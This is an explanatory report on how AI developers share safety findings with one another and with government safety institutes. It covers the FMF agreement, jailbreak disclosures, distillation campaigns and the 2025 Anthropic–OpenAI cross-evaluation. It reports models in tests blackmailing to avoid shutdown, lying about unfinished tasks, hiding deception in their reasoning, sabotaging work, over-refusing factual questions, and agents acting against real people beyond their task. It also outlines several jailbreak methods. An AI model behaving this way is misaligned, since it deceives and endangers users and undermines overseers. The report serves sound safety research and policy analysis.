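# Safety Information Sharing Among Competing AI Developers and With Government Safety Institutes

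## What safety information is and who holds it

Safety information is knowledge held by one organization that would help another prevent or limit serious harm from AI. Most of it comes from frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These companies test their models before release, monitor how customers use them and investigate what goes wrong. They also compete for the same customers, and most of what they share about their findings with one another or their governments is shared voluntarily.

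A case from June 2026 involved many of the parties. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, which trains its own models and is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's models. The following evening the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use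 Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

The finding may have mattered to OpenAI and Google as well. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic maintained that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic had strong reason to play the finding down, and officials insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. But if Anthropic was right, the finding concerned its rivals at least as much, because their models could do without a bypass what Fable 5 did only with one.

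Other jailbreaks do carry over from one company's model to another's. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two that worked, in almost the same wording, on the products of seven or eight companies. The center, at Carnegie Mellon University, relays reports of software flaws from the people who find them to the software's makers. Two outside researchers each reported one of the jailbreaks to the center, and no developer reported either. The center notified five companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18, and X, for the chatbot Grok, on April 8, then published its notice on April 25. According to the notice, various vendors altered their services, but it doesn't show which company fixed what. Of the seven companies listed, only DeepSeek had sent a statement.

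### Who else needs to know

The obvious channel between rivals is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee. In March 2025 they agreed to share certain safety information with one another. A warning sent only to FMF members would have missed DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which all had products on the CERT Coordination Center's list.

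In the US government, the natural recipient of safety information is a small center inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The department created the center as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaint at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Carvao (2025) interpreted the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. By October 2026 the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to use the president's preferred term for AI. It had signed its latest agreements with developers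 as CAISI.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's duties are to act as industry's primary point of contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and argues abroad against regulation that the US government considers burdensome. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center lost two directors in 2026, and in November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

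That British counterpart was also founded in November 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech, while insisting that the institute's work would not change. In July 2026, ministers announced its move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). UK AISI tests models before their release, but it has no legal power to demand them and depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier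 AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

Independent evaluators, such as the Californian non-profit METR, are private organizations that test models they did not build. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had several of them, along with UK AISI and the US government, attack its safeguards. An evaluator that works for several developers may be the first to notice that they share a weakness, but it also depends on them for access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest "entirely" on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors of their choosing. This overlooks the tests run by the two government institutes, though they too can test only what a developer agrees to show them.

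### Five kinds of safety information

Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The FMF's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) defines each. Safety information also includes incidents and protective methods, and who learns of it first varies considerably among the five kinds.

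Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt the way it works. This category includes jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in a model's training data. Outsiders, such as the two researchers in 2025, or rivals, such as Amazon, often find these flaws. The model's maker needs the details to fix the flaw, and other developers need them to test the same attack on their own systems. They need the details quickly because an attacker who knows the same trick can keep using it until each maker blocks it.

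Threat information covers who is behind an attack or misuse, what they want and how they work. The developer whose service they use sees them first because only it can inspect their accounts. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI published an account of a covert Iranian influence operation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven such publications from February 2024 to June 2025, including this one. With this information, rivals could search their own services for the same people, who can easily move to another chatbot after a ban, and police or social networks could trace their activity elsewhere. The FMF's definition is narrower, covering attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or to manipulate them. Read strictly, it excludes a propagandist who opens an ordinary account and asks for slogans.

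A capability of concern is something a model can do that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. Anthropic's Mythos, which the company released to a small group in April 2026, could find previously unknown security holes in software and combine them into working attacks. A developer usually discovers such an ability in its own tests before release. Government testers sometimes find it too, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently give them versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A rival that hears of the ability learns what its own next model may be able to do, though it has nothing to patch. People whose software is open to attack have the most to gain from hearing of it. Anthropic gave Mythos first to 12 technology and financial firms and then to some 40 more US companies,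 so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

Incidents are events in which an AI system did harm or nearly did. Whoever was running the system tends to know first, and that may not be a developer. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access and added live monitoring. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes to help others doing similar work, and mentions that several organizations had had similar incidents. Learning about each other's incidents could have helped these organizations before their own tests went wrong.

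Protective methods are ways to prevent, detect or limit harm, and the safety staff who developed them know best which ones failed. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this makes its service less attractive to customers. A rival considering the same policy would want to know how many attacks it had helped catch. Developers can publish much of this knowledge, and the FMF issued a taxonomy of defenses against biological misuse in July 2025. But publishing exactly how a filter works would also help attackers evade it.

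A finding can be more than one kind of safety information. The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether Amazon had found a serious vulnerability or only a capability that many models already had. The two sides also had no common measure of severity because, as Anthropic later observed, there is no agreed scale for jailbreaks.

### Sharing, reporting, response and publication

The FMF's brief distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response along four dimensions. People often use the first two terms interchangeably.

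| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, from the moment someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Several ways at once | One way, usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
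| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Sharing happens before any event calls for it. It is usually voluntary and lasts only as long as the participants trust one another. Reporting begins when an event meets a written definition. A law or an order normally requires it, though a company may also report voluntarily. Response means stopping the damage, and the affected developer's own engineers, lawyers and security staff mostly lead it. Timely reporting does not guarantee a response, because the authority that receives the reports may have nobody able to act on them.

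The FMF uses this distinction to argue that near-misses and early warnings should be shared voluntarily, because companies would share less if taking part in a sharing forum could trigger a legal duty to report. The argument is plausible, but it also suits the FMF's members, who would bear that duty. Under a voluntary system, a government learns of a near-miss only if a developer chooses to disclose it. The FMF also ruled out any role for itself in mandatory reporting in its slides for a NIST workshop two days after the brief.

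Jassy's phone call doesn't fit these categories well. No law required it, and Anthropic knew of no harm that the jailbreak had done, so by the FMF's definitions the call was voluntary sharing with government. But the information went only one way, to an official whose colleagues could act on it, and it concerned another company's product. The FMF warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a penalty. In this case the penalty came about a day later and fell on Anthropic, which had not made the call. The models were back by July 1, when Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also promised to pass on newly discovered jailbreaks and patterns of abuse quickly as part of its work with the US government.

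Ordinary publication differs from all three. Its best-known form is the system card, a document that a developer issues with a new model to describe the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Anyone can read a system card, including attackers and competitors, so the developer leaves out whatever it would not want them to see. The developer also chooses when to publish, and no particular reader is responsible for acting on the contents. UK AISI called its August disclosure an incident report, but the institute posted it on a public website, which makes it publication whether or not the institute also notified an authority.

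When a finding travels by none of these routes, it may end up stovepiped, meaning that it moves up and down within one organization without reaching others who need it. The word comes from intelligence work, where agencies that each collected one kind of material, such as intercepted messages or satellite images, sent it up their own chains of command, and nobody combined it. Stovepiping became a familiar complaint after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A developer stovepipes a finding if it quietly fixes a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models. Quietly fixing a jailbreak that works only on its own model doesn't count, because other developers lose nothing useful.

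### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to work toward sharing information, among themselves and with governments, on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, through a forum that they would set up or join. Within a week four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose mandate, according to its *Progress Update*, was to "establish trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information". At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which repeated the aim of working toward information sharing and added that companies should give trusted parties, such as their home governments, the details that they could not make public. Neither document set a deadline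 or specified what a company had to share. The FMF's members signed their own agreement twenty months after the White House commitments.

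## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

For most of those twenty months, members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) warned one another informally, if at all. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had launched the forum on July 26, 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the forum's *Publications* page. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute before it can become a member. The report also lists a board made up of one executive from each member company, most of whom work on policy or public affairs. The companies that hold the information therefore also govern the body that reports on how well they share it. The forum had operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in 2025. It is a 501(c)(6) organization,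 the US tax category for business associations, and has a policy against lobbying, according to Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*.

### Warnings before the agreement

The best-documented early warning concerned many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic made public on April 2, 2024. An attacker fills a very long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and after enough of them the model tends to answer a real one. The technique worked on Anthropic's models and on those of other companies. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company briefed other developers before publishing and shared the details in confidence with many researchers at universities and competing AI companies. By then it had introduced some defenses on its own systems. One method, which screened and altered prompts before they reached the model, cut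 the attack's success rate in one case from 61% to 2%.

Anthropic gave several reasons for publishing the jailbreak. It wanted more people working on a fix, because training a model to refuse such prompts had only delayed the jailbreak. It thought others would soon find the attack anyway because it was so simple. It also judged that models at the time did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks. This last reason weakens as models improve. A developer that found an equally broad jailbreak in 2026, on a model that can build working cyberattacks, would have much more reason to tell only the people who could fix it, and would need a confidential way to reach them.

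Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's account. Anyone could test the technique once the paper was out, but Anthropic did not name the companies it had briefed, say how far ahead it told them or report what they changed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* offers some support. It mentions that the forum helped give researchers at other firms early notice of jailbreaks that Anthropic published and of OpenAI's threat-intelligence reports. However, it does not name many-shot jailbreaking, and Anthropic is one of the forum's founders. These briefings also drew on work that the companies published themselves, and it was harder to share information that they did not intend to publish.

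### What the members agreed

The FMF announced its agreement on March 28, 2025. Over the previous year, its staff had worked with the members' technical experts and lawyers to settle what the companies could share and what legal protections they needed. All six members signed, and only they could take part.

Information shared under the agreement must concern vulnerabilities, threats or capabilities of concern that are unique to frontier AI. The stated aim is to manage risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. This excludes many harms attributed to AI, such as biased decisions or bad medical advice. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that the narrow scope brings together teams who work on the same dangers and spares them large numbers of reports they can't use.

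The agreement also limits what a company may do with the information it receives. The same brief lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Detect attacks better and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to close known safety gaps, including with synthetic data |
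| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including automated benchmarks and staged attacks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defenses against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research, including independent testing |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot anomalous behavior, unauthorized access or misuse |
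| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

These limits are the most visible protection for intellectual property. If OpenAI tells Google how a jailbreak got past one of its filters, and the explanation reveals something about how the filter works, Google may use that information to repair its own filter but not to make Gemini more attractive to customers. The limits also help companies comply with antitrust law, because competitors that discuss only their defenses have less opportunity to coordinate on products or prices.

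In practice, safety information may be hard to separate from commercially useful information. Synthetic data that closes a safety gap could make a model more useful in other ways, and an engineer who has read a rival's explanation can't forget it. The FMF says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it has not explained how they work.

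The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has not published the agreement. Outsiders know that sharing is voluntary, but not whether signing created any duty to pass on a serious finding, how quickly members are supposed to act, or who decides whether an item is in scope. The FMF has not disclosed how many items the companies have exchanged, which company supplied the most, or whether any has only received. It has also not said what would happen to a member that used a rival's information for a purpose outside the list of permitted purposes.

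### Results of the first year

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

The FMF had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, questions that a biologist or security engineer might ask for good reasons and an attacker for bad ones. The resources include documents on emerging practice for how models answer these prompts and datasets for testing the answers. Three months later, the FMF said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

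All of this is the members' own account, given through an organization they govern. It includes no named case in which one company reported a flaw and another fixed it. The claims may well be true, and there are good reasons not to publicize a jailbreak, but readers can't tell from this account how often the members share findings or whether they share their most important ones.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from outside the FMF. It describes a test by the research organization FAR.AI of how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each broken for under $300. xAI is not in the FMF, but Google is a founding member. If the agreement had spread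 the best defenses evenly among members, Google's model should have come closer to the other two. However, Google may have had the information without acting on it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was already on the market at the beginning of 2026, months before Fable 5. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting entirely of defenses that some developers already used, which suggests that the gap is due more to slow adoption than to a lack of known methods.

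The forum's most checkable product so far is a scale for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (November 10, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. Anthropic had worked on an early draft of such a scale with partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access program for Mythos, and published it when it put Fable 5 back online. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents an industry-wide version that covers only cyber jailbreaks. The framework combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

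With such a scale, Amazon and Anthropic could at least have used the same four scores when they disagreed in June. The announcement includes praise for the framework from executives at five members, but no statement from Meta. The FMF is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings and is taking public comments until December 21, 2026.

There is less evidence of progress on admitting other companies. In February the FMF planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to build further channels with governments. In May it still described the sharing as a pilot among its six members that it would later expand. Its public list of briefs and news shows no new participant through the end of July. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that no startup or smaller company belongs to the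 forum. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are meanwhile planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Independent researchers find many of the jailbreaks but are even further removed from the information-sharing channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that these researchers have no safe and reliable way to report their findings to AI companies. Gleave has direct experience of the problem because he runs FAR.AI. If a researcher can't report a jailbreak to any member, the members can't share that finding with one another.

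### The distillation case

The public record is fuller for one threat, adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Adversarial distillation is distilling a rival's model without permission, often through accounts that hide who is behind them.

In February 2026, three FMF members made public disclosures that together revealed a pattern of industrial-scale copying by Chinese developers. On February 12, Google's threat-intelligence group published a report, and OpenAI sent a letter to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic made its disclosure on February 23, the same day the FMF issued a brief on the subject. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both named DeepSeek.

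On April 6, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect attempts to copy their models. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but it is the best outside evidence that members have used the forum against a particular threat. The shared information would presumably count as threat information even under the FMF's narrow definition.

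The companies had good reason to share information, because each saw only part of the activity. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the firms deliberately spread their requests over many providers and resellers so that no single company would notice, and their software switched to another route when one was blocked.

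An account that asks Claude for thousands of worked solutions may look like a busy customer unless it is known that accounts on the same network are putting the same questions to ChatGPT and Gemini. Just Security's article cites a list of useful clues from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts. Two companies can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from text, to check whether they received an identical prompt without showing it to each other. But the agencies' list of targets includes Grok, so xAI, which is outside the FMF, has some of the clues.

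Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, testified to a House subcommittee on June 4. In his written testimony, he asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and added that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. In spoken remarks quoted by Just Security, he said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", again because of antitrust concerns.

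When companies compare clues to identify distillation, each still decides for itself what to do. But countering it together might involve agreeing to ban the same customers or hold back the same features, decisions that competitors normally have to make separately. More than a year after signing the agreement, members could warn one another about a distillation campaign but had not discussed a joint response.

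Meserole is credible about what the members had not done, since the admission does them little credit. His explanation deserves more caution because the members would benefit from legal relief. The Just Security article deserves similar caution because its writers helped develop a bill that would provide that relief, though it concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. The legal worry does predate the hearing, since the companies were already unsure in April what they could lawfully share, according to a summary of Bloomberg's report by ICLE, a law and economics research center.

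The copying continued after the companies began sharing information. A White House official, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an operation that began by early July. Its operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their protected reasoning, which the company withholds from users. Neither case proves that the sharing failed, because no one has published how many campaigns it helped stop.

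### Is distillation a safety problem?

The companies have a commercial interest here. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate hearing that people largely regard some distillation by researchers as legitimate, so long as they are not trying to build a commercial competitor. The US agencies stress that copying saves Chinese companies time and money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) separates authorized from adversarial distillation mainly by whether the copier has permission. A company that copied a rival model's ability to write advertisements, while keeping its own model just as safe, would break the rival's terms of use and might take its customers, but it would not put anyone in danger.

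The danger arises when the copied ability is hazardous. A student model can learn to write attack code from its teacher's answers while learning little of the teacher's safety training. If its maker releases the model for anyone to download, users can easily remove any refusal training it has, and the maker can't monitor their use as it could through a commercial service.

Copying also shortens the time defenders have to prepare. Meserole told the subcommittee that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. How much of the change is due to distillation is uncertain, since Chinese developers also do capable research of their own. A separate Just Security article argues that the government should act chiefly to keep these abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, which it distinguishes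 from protecting American firms against theft.

Distillation is both a safety problem and a commercial one, and the same list of suspicious accounts helps with both. A company that reports a distillation campaign to its rivals gives away little and may get useful clues in return, while one that reports an embarrassing weakness in its own model takes a risk for its competitors' benefit. The best outside evidence that the FMF's channel works concerns distillation, so it is a poor guide to how members behave when their safety and commercial interests conflict.

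### What falls inside the scope

The agreement applies most clearly to a jailbreak that works on several members' models. The published definition of a vulnerability mentions jailbreaks by name, and recipients may use the details to test and repair their own systems. The agreement is less clear about passing the information on. If Anthropic had told Google about the Fable 5 jailbreak through the FMF, Google could have tried it on Gemini, but none of the nine permitted uses clearly covers warning the White House about Anthropic's model. Amazon had found the jailbreak itself, so limits on recipients might not have stopped Andy Jassy from raising it with officials.

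An unexpected biology result would also qualify in most cases, for example if a developer's tests showed that an unreleased model could guide a beginner through laboratory problems that normally require a trained virologist. The FMF lists abilities related to biological weapons among its examples of capabilities of concern. Members also have some common measures for comparing such results, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. The FMF helps fund the test, which is available to developers' safety teams.

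It is less certain how much detail the other developers would get. In March 2025 the FMF proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: public, shared only with trusted networks of experts, and kept by the developer. A developer could therefore tell its rivals that its model had crossed a worrying threshold but withhold the tasks that showed it. The agreement covers only information unique to frontier AI, so it might not cover a result from a specialized biology program.

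Deceptive behavior in an internal model fits the agreement's categories least well. Suppose a developer notices that a model still in training hides its mistakes from its testers, and no outsider has used the model. There is no attacker, so the behavior isn't a threat as the FMF defines the term. It might count as a vulnerability, since the definition includes weaknesses that compromise a model's safety or intended functionality, but the examples all involve attacks on the model. It might also count as a capability of concern, a category that includes "model autonomy", although a tendency to deceive is not quite the same as an ability to cause large-scale harm.

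The FMF regards such behavior as a safety problem. Its May 2026 brief mentions loss of control among the risks of frontier AI, and the research fund it manages has paid for work on detecting deception. If a developer shared the finding, the others could use it to change how they train their models, which is one of the nine permitted uses. But they would need to know what in the training had produced the behavior, and developers guard their training methods closely.

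## Developers testing each other's models

Developers can sometimes find deceptive behavior in a rival's model for themselves, at least once the model is on sale. In a cross-developer evaluation, one developer runs its own safety tests on a competitor's model. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and no frontier developers have published another mutual evaluation since.

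A written report can cover only what a developer thought to test and was willing to disclose. When a competitor does the testing, the model's developer also sees how the model handles situations its own staff did not think of, and it may be able to reuse the tests on its next model. Testing by competitors is especially useful for behavior such as deception, which testers look for by inventing scenarios and watching what the model does. The number of possible scenarios is enormous, and Anthropic wrote in a passage quoted by VentureBeat that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone."

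A developer can test a rival's models without the rival's help. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Many of the models resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios that left them few other options, according to Fortune (2025). But a company that tests this way has only a customer's access, so it has to work around the rival's safeguards and obey the rival's terms of service. In a mutual exercise, each company can switch off some safeguards for the other.

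### The exercise of summer 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in June and early July 2025 and published the results together on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of these models except GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could reason at length before answering. Anthropic left out o3-pro, a version of o3 that reasons for longer, because Anthropic's testing tools did not work well with it.

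OpenAI (2025) accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which lets customers connect their own software to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models themselves. Such safeguards typically include filters for dangerous prompts and answers. The results therefore show how the models behaved under pressure, but are weaker evidence of how safe ChatGPT or Claude was for an ordinary user.

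OpenAI began with the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should put its developer's policies first, then the instructions of the business using it, then the user's requests. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret while the user tried to trick it into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. In longer conversations, where users kept pushing the model to break its instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and much better than the other OpenAI models.

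The Claude models did less well against jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, such as translating it or falsely claiming that the usual rules no longer applied. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of errors by the automated grader, but they did have a weakness when questions were reworded to be about the past. Both answered a question about the best tactics for promoting racism when it was changed to ask which tactics had worked historically. It is debatable whether this was a serious failure, since the answers listed things like Jim Crow laws and redlining. o4-mini failed more clearly when it gave detailed advice on faking a restaurant's hygiene records to a user who asked how owners had done it in the past.

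In another test, the models had to act as a math tutor and never give away the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on, which surprised OpenAI. The most successful attack, which fooled all but one of the models, was a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to outside authority, such as a message from a program director, but often believed users who said the rules had changed, while o3 showed the opposite pattern.

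The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time on factual questions when they had no web access. Opus 4 would not write a short biography of Sarah Fisher Ames, a sculptor known for her busts of Abraham Lincoln, while o3 wrote a detailed one that OpenAI judged correct. In the test on real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more information. In a second test, of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers and differed mainly in how often they guessed.

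The last group of tests looked for scheming, meaning that a model secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve. OpenAI had designed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and ran each one 100 times per model. In one, the model received an impossible programming task, and the testers checked whether it would claim to have finished. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini schemed more. Before lying, o3 usually wrote plainly in its reasoning that it was going to. Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with deception even while deceiving, which would make its deception harder to catch by reading its reasoning.

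### Anthropic's results

Anthropic relied more on automated testers. Agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and another agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, lasting about 100 turns apiece. Researchers also built fictional scenarios by hand. The table draws on a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and takes its blackmail rates from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*.

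| Behavior | Result |
|---|---|
| Cooperation with misuse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing to help than o3 or the Claude models |
| Sycophancy | Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 most often endorsed users' delusions |
| Whistleblowing | All models sometimes reported large-scale crimes by their organization, Opus 4 slightly more often than the rest |
| Blackmail to avoid shutdown | All models did it at least sometimes, including o3 in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1% |
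| Subtle sabotage | Claude models succeeded most often, mainly because they were more capable agents |
| Inappropriate refusals | o3 refused in about 4% of extreme cases, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |

The misuse results were the most serious. In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-4.1 about security planning for sporting events, and the model eventually gave explosive formulas, bomb-timer diagrams and weak points at particular arenas. The system prompt in these tests encouraged the model to comply, but the user rarely needed more than a direct request.

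Accounts of the sycophancy results differ. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic considered sycophancy a problem to some degree in every model except o3. Yet IBTimes UK describes a conversation in which o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient who believed an oncologist was poisoning them. Both accounts can be right if o3 was much less sycophantic than the other models on average but still failed badly occasionally.

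Anthropic did not consider any of the models egregiously misaligned. It judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 in most respects, a finding it would probably not have published if it had wanted only to embarrass a rival.

### What each company learned

OpenAI did not describe any flaw in its models as a surprise. It wrote that Anthropic's results on misuse and sycophancy generally matched its own priorities, and that GPT-5, released in early August, had improved on both. It also welcomed outside confirmation that its reasoning models performed well. It is plausible that OpenAI was already fixing these problems, though a company has an obvious reason to say so when a rival finds them. Users had complained publicly about ChatGPT's sycophancy, and OpenAI had already withdrawn updates that made it worse.

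The test methods may have been more useful to OpenAI than the scores. Anthropic tested situations outside OpenAI's usual range, including whistleblowing, bizarre behavior and conversations about spirituality and gratitude. OpenAI found these tests valuable for checking whether its models behaved well in less conventional settings.

OpenAI's tests gave Anthropic fairly specific leads: the weakness on questions about the past, the very high refusal rate, the tutoring test in which Opus 4 did worse than a smaller model, and Opus 4's evasive reasoning. Anthropic's own tests also found that Opus 4 was among the worst models for going along with delusions. An engineer could act on any of these. But OpenAI did not credit any particular change in GPT-5 to Anthropic's tests, and there is no well-documented case from the exercise of a company fixing a flaw because its rival found it.

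Both companies replied to the results partly by pointing to newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They have since replaced all six tested models with much more capable ones, so the scores no longer describe their current models.

### How far to trust the comparisons

Each company had developed many of its tests on its own models, which makes direct comparisons difficult. For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI's testers had looked for prompts that fooled particular OpenAI models and then replayed them on Claude. Such prompts often work less well on other models, so Claude's small lead over o3 may not mean much. OpenAI had also developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. That should have favored Claude, but the two companies' models did about equally well overall, so if anything the result is slightly worse for Claude than it looks.

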